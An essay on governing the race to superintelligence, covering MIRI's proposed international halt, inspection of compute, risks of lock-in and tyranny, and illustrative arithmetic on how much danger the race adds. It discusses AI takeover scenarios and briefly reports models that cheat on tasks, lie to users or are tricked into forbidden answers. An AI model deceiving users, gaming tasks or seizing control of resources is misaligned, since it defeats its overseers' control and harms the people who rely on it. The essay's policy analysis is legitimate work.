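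A limit on computing power would not work for long by itself. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, training below the lower limit would match what now takes a hundred times as much computing. A single invention can also bring a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. The draft therefore bans some research too. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, so governments could keep track of them through interviews and whistleblowers.

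A country that broke the rules would first face diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt its work. Eliezer Yudkowsky was more explicit in a 2023 TIME article, which Katzke and Futerman quote, saying that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman doubt that such strikes would often be necessary, because a state that trusted others to hold back would have no reason to build superintelligence itself. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues for a ban in Persuasion and would put pressure on countries outside it through export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence.

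The ban would still rely on threats, as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction does. Its trigger would be clearer, because inspectors can count chips and operations more easily than they can judge how close a laboratory is to an intelligence explosion. But a government whose data centre had been bombed might go to war.

A government could also leave the agreement openly. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips, one that left could start training at once and restart the race, giving the others little time to stop it. If members instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version because it would be easier to agree on and would let people keep using today's AI.

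*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier MIRI paper, rates four possible futures by how much of each danger they involve. One of these dangers is "lock-in", a harmful order, such as a worldwide dictatorship, that nobody can later undo.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
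| Private companies, little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Two researchers who favour a halt made these ratings, so the most informative is the one that counts against their own plan. They rate the danger of lock-in as medium even if a halt succeeds. MIRI's draft would have governments monitor researchers and control computing, and a would-be dictator could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the present course is worse, because it would probably leave control of superintelligence with between one and ten people at a private company.

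A halt also has to end somehow. Under the draft, governments might lift it after researchers had spent years solving alignment problems and agreed on methods that work. They might also require that development take place in a single project under global monitoring. MIRI's plan could therefore lead back to something like the consortium, decades later and with better science, and people would still have to decide who controlled it.

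Scher and colleagues acknowledged that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to sign a ban. Miotti points to growing support for one, including from Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. He also argues that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons once looked just as hopeless, yet nobody has used one in war since 1945. But the comparison makes a ban look more promising than it is. Several more countries built bombs after 1945, and peace lasted partly because they feared retaliation, whereas a ban on superintelligence would fail as soon as one country built it.

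### Whether inspectors could recognise a violation

Both plans work only if governments can tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work. Katzke and Futerman think governments could do this. They use a test from Vaynman and Volpe's study of why states manage to control some weapons and not others. Arms control works best when inspectors can easily distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the technology is not built into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors can then check the technology without learning much else.

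Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails this test, but they think superintelligence passes. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, which are visible by satellite. Nobody would be using superintelligence yet, so it would not be part of the economy. Governments could protect their secrets by keeping the training computers away from those that run military AI.

Vaynman and Volpe reach almost the opposite conclusion in their essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military forms are too alike and too widespread for inspectors to check one without exposing the other. They reject the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, since its inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's military forces.

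Vaynman and Volpe disagree with Katzke and Futerman partly because the two pairs expect different kinds of AI. Vaynman and Volpe treat even AGI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and assume that the great powers will reach each milestone at about the same time. Katzke and Futerman discuss one decisive system that does not exist yet. A treaty could in principle cover that system without touching most general-purpose AI. But the companies trying to build superintelligence also sell AI to millions of customers, often using the same data centres for both, so satellite pictures could not distinguish the two kinds of work.

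MIRI's draft partly avoids this problem by limiting the size of all training, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would need to know whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one, but not whether the model was for military or civilian use. Scher and colleagues say that checking this would at first require continuous physical access. Vaynman and Volpe's objection therefore still applies in a weaker form, because a government might not want foreign inspectors inside buildings where its army's AI runs.

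Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that their argument could fail if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. The second change seems to be happening already, as MIRI puts the saving in computing power at threefold each year. Verification is probably practical for the largest training projects today, but it will get harder each year that governments wait.

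Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" instead of a treaty. The leading states and companies would agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware or adding markers that others could check. Companies would join because governments would pay more for approved products and might shut out firms that refused. States could then see what their rivals' armies were using, which might calm some fears. But members could still build more powerful AI as fast as they liked, so the cartel would do little about loss of control.

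On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

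Even if that exchange went ahead on time, it would not limit what either country builds. Karl Mueller, in the same 2025 collection, did recommend a dialogue as a small way to make peace more attractive to both sides. MIRI's plan would also start with measures to build confidence and openness before any limits. Because the dialogue has two names, an early meeting could discuss whether both governments think they are talking about superintelligence.

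### Whether a careful developer could keep control

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that even the most careful developer would fail. In their 2025 book, quoted by Scher and colleagues, they write that superintelligence would cause human extinction if anyone built it "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like today's understanding of AI. On this view, a consortium with no rivals would also cause extinction, perhaps a few years later than a race would.

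Developers use an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until a model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read the model's goals from those numbers or set them by hand. As models get better at long tasks, they also get better at pursuing whatever goals they have. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* adds that an agent better than humans at planning, persuasion and coordination can gain control of the resources and institutions that people depend on. Even if the AI hated no one, humans could lose their say in the future because it arranged the world to suit itself.

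Most engineering gets safer through failure. When an aircraft crashes, investigators study it and designers fix the fault. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems powerful enough that humanity could not recover from a failure. Even patient testing of a weaker system would not show how a more powerful one would behave once it could overpower its makers.

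People who think superintelligence would be dangerous even without a race point out that developers have not solved much easier problems than controlling it. Users can still trick leading models into giving forbidden answers, and some models cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. These failures show that present methods are unreliable, but the developers were all competing, so nobody can tell from their record how much a company could have fixed with ten more years.

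A consortium would have those years. It might use early AI systems to do the safety research, as OpenAI planned to do with a team it later disbanded. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work, because an AI capable enough to solve the problem may not be safe to trust. They concede that the plan might succeed if companies were much more cautious than they are now. A project without rivals would be the best place to try it.

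The danger also depends on what "careful" means. A developer who refused to build superintelligence until the science was sound might wait for decades, but would run almost no risk in the meantime. One who ran every available test and then built it with present methods would almost certainly cause a disaster, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. Armstrong and colleagues assume that any developer can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that today's developers can achieve it at any speed, so they propose stopping.

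Their argument gives good reasons to think that control would be difficult and that a first failure might be the last, but these reasons fall well short of justifying near certainty. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more moderate. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they say there are reasonable arguments that AI takeover is the default outcome "without concerted efforts to prevent it". A consortium could make those efforts, so on their account removing the race might help a great deal.

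Even an obedient superintelligence could bring change too quickly for people to manage. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within a day. A sole developer could release its inventions slowly, which companies competing for customers would find hard to do. But it would have to want to release them slowly, and the people running it would be under pressure to release cures for diseases as soon as they had them.

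### Rule by the people who run the project

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a superintelligence under human control could give one country, one company or even one person almost all the world's power, and ending the race would not remove that danger.

Aschenbrenner feared a dictator with obedient robotic soldiers, and MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several other ways a person, company or country could gain control. An engineer could hide instructions in the software that runs an army and take command of it later. A company could raise its own army if robots could build factories that built more robots. A country with a brief lead might gain permanent dominance without fighting by claiming scarce minerals, sites for power stations or positions in space before others understood their value.

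In 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, their fellow co-founder of OpenAI, objecting to a proposed structure for the organisation that would let him "become a dictator" if he chose to (Reason, 2026). They were worried about who would control OpenAI, and that worry would have applied equally if OpenAI had been the only AI laboratory in the world.

Democracies normally limit their leaders by ensuring that others can resist them. Courts can rule against a president, and soldiers can refuse illegal orders. Katzke and Futerman cite Deudney and Singh, who argue that superintelligence may be incompatible with this tradition because nobody could place credible limits on so much power. If so, the best remaining hope would be a benevolent despot. For example, if the project's director refused a legislature's order to hand over control, the police might be unable to arrest a director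 whom a superintelligence protected.

An international project would have some protection that a national one lacks. Its members would distrust each other, so each would have reason to watch for hidden instructions in the system and object if another tried to take over. The design could also require several governments to approve any major use of the system. These safeguards would protect the members from each other better than they would protect everyone else. The United States and China might agree on terms that suited them both and impose them on other countries, which would have no rival superpower to turn to.

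Oversight would also depend on people understanding what they were approving. If the system's plans were too complex to follow, a committee from twenty countries could be no better at judging them than a single president.

### One holder or several

Some people see a sole holder as the way to peace. While several countries are competing, each has to fear being overtaken. Once one has won decisively, or a joint project has replaced them all, the holder can stop hurrying and its former rivals can gain nothing by attacking. Bostrom's singleton would keep the peace this way, and so would the United States in Aschenbrenner's account, if it kept its promises.

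An economic version of the argument applies even to a superintelligence that has escaped human control. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* argues that a greedy AI with no competitors might spare humanity out of self-interest. A bandit who passes through a village once takes everything, but one who plans to stay for years gains more by leaving the villagers enough to plant next year's crop, because he will take part of that too. An AI that controlled the whole world would likewise have an "encompassing interest" in what people produced.

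This argument holds only while human work is worth something to the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to replace nearly all skilled labour after an intelligence explosion. An AI that could replace every farmer and engineer using fewer resources than it takes to feed them would lose its reason to keep them alive. The argument works better for a human ruler, who might want living subjects for other reasons, though Bostrom's warning about a bad singleton would still apply.

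*The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AI, traces the case for several holders to Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BC. He thought the Roman Republic was stable because its consuls, senate and assemblies could each block the others, so any attempt to seize control would meet resistance. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* finds a similar benefit in competition between AIs, because people who could move to a rival AI's protection would be harder to exploit.

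The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) applies this to the contest with China. It argues that the United States can beat China at building advanced AI but not at centralising power, which is easier for an authoritarian state. A democracy that put all its AI under one authority would give up its advantage. This is a good answer to people who want to centralise AI to defend freedom. It does not answer the military argument, because a country that lost the race badly might lose its free institutions however well it had designed them.

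Polybius's checks worked because no Roman institution was vastly stronger than the rest. An intelligence explosion could upset that balance even if every holder progressed in the same way. Suppose two countries start with equal output, but one begins growing a year earlier. If each doubles its output every year, the leader always has twice the other's output. If each country's output instead doubles in its first year of growth, quadruples in its second and grows eightfold in its third, the leader has twice the other's output one year after it starts, four times after two years and eight times after three. Several holders would then become one, unless the leader shared its technology or agreed to slow down.

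Several holders could also keep racing, and the least careful of them might decide the outcome for everyone. The Bulletin article accepts that nobody should give an unverified stranger the means to make a pathogen, and therefore favours divided control without calling for open access to everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly recommend spreading data centres and chip factories across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties.

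In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) describe freedom as a narrow corridor between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. AGI could push a country out on either side, by helping the government watch and control everybody or by making private groups so powerful that the government no longer matters. A sole holder increases the danger of government control, while many holders increase the danger that the government loses its power.

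Several governments could share control of a single system that none could use alone. This might be better than either a single holder or a race, because it would remove the reason to race while keeping some of the checks on power that Polybius described. The arrangement would have to be in place before the system existed. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that agreements to share power in general are feasible only before an intelligence explosion, while nobody yet knows who would be giving up the most.

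### How much of the danger comes from the race

Whether the race is the "main source" of danger depends on what one compares it with. Let r₀ be the probability of disaster if one careful developer builds superintelligence without rivals, and r₁ the probability if several race to build it. The share of the danger that the race adds is

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

Suppose r₀ is 5 percent and r₁ is 25 percent. The race then adds 20 of the 25 points, or 80 percent of the danger. Now suppose that Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly right, so r₀ is 90 percent and r₁ is 95 percent. The race then adds only 5 of the 95 points, or about 5 percent of the danger. In these illustrative cases, two people could agree completely about how competition affects safety and still disagree about whether it is the main danger, because one thinks the control problem can be solved with enough time and the other does not.

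The answer also changes if "disaster" includes tyranny. In the first example, suppose that if no other disaster has occurred, there is a 15 percent chance that whoever ends up in control abuses that power. This chance might be the same with or without a race, or higher for a sole developer because no rival could resist it.

| Assumptions (all illustrative) | One careful developer | Race | Share the race adds |
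|---|---|---|---|
| Control is feasible with enough time | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| Control is nearly impossible with present methods | 90% | 95% | 5% |
| First row, plus a 15% chance of tyranny either way | 19.3% | 36.3% | 47% |
| First row, plus a chance of tyranny of 30% for a sole developer and 15% in a race | 33.5% | 36.3% | 8% |

If the sole developer had a 40 percent chance of becoming a tyrant, its total risk would be 43 percent, and ending the race this way would make things worse. People who fear dictatorship more than accidents therefore have a reason to oppose a single project, even if they accept everything Brundage says about corner-cutting.

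The calculation assumes that somebody builds superintelligence with or without a race, but the race may be the reason anyone builds it so soon. Scher and colleagues say that Musk has indicated he joined partly because he believed it would happen even without him. Suppose that, without a race, there were only a 20 percent chance that anybody built superintelligence before the science was ready. With r₀ at 90 percent, the total risk would be 18 percent, compared with 95 percent in a race that was certain to produce it. The race would then account for 81 percent of the danger, even though no developer could control the result. This is why MIRI's researchers can consistently think that careful engineering would not save anyone and also describe the companies as stuck in a collective action problem that only an agreement can solve.

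Nobody has measured r₀ or r₁. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI surpassed humans at every task. The question did not specify a patient developer with no competitors, so the answers mix the danger of the technology with the danger of the race. Asking experts about development with and without competitors would at least show which of the two disagreements they are having.

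For a government, which danger to address first may matter more than how much of the total danger each one accounts for. Predd and colleagues argue that people need a way to live with advanced AI while keeping real control over their own lives, and that they can develop one only if competing powers remain stable enough in the meantime. On that view, a truce would be worth having even if it directly removed only a small part of the danger, because reducing the rest takes time that a race does not allow.
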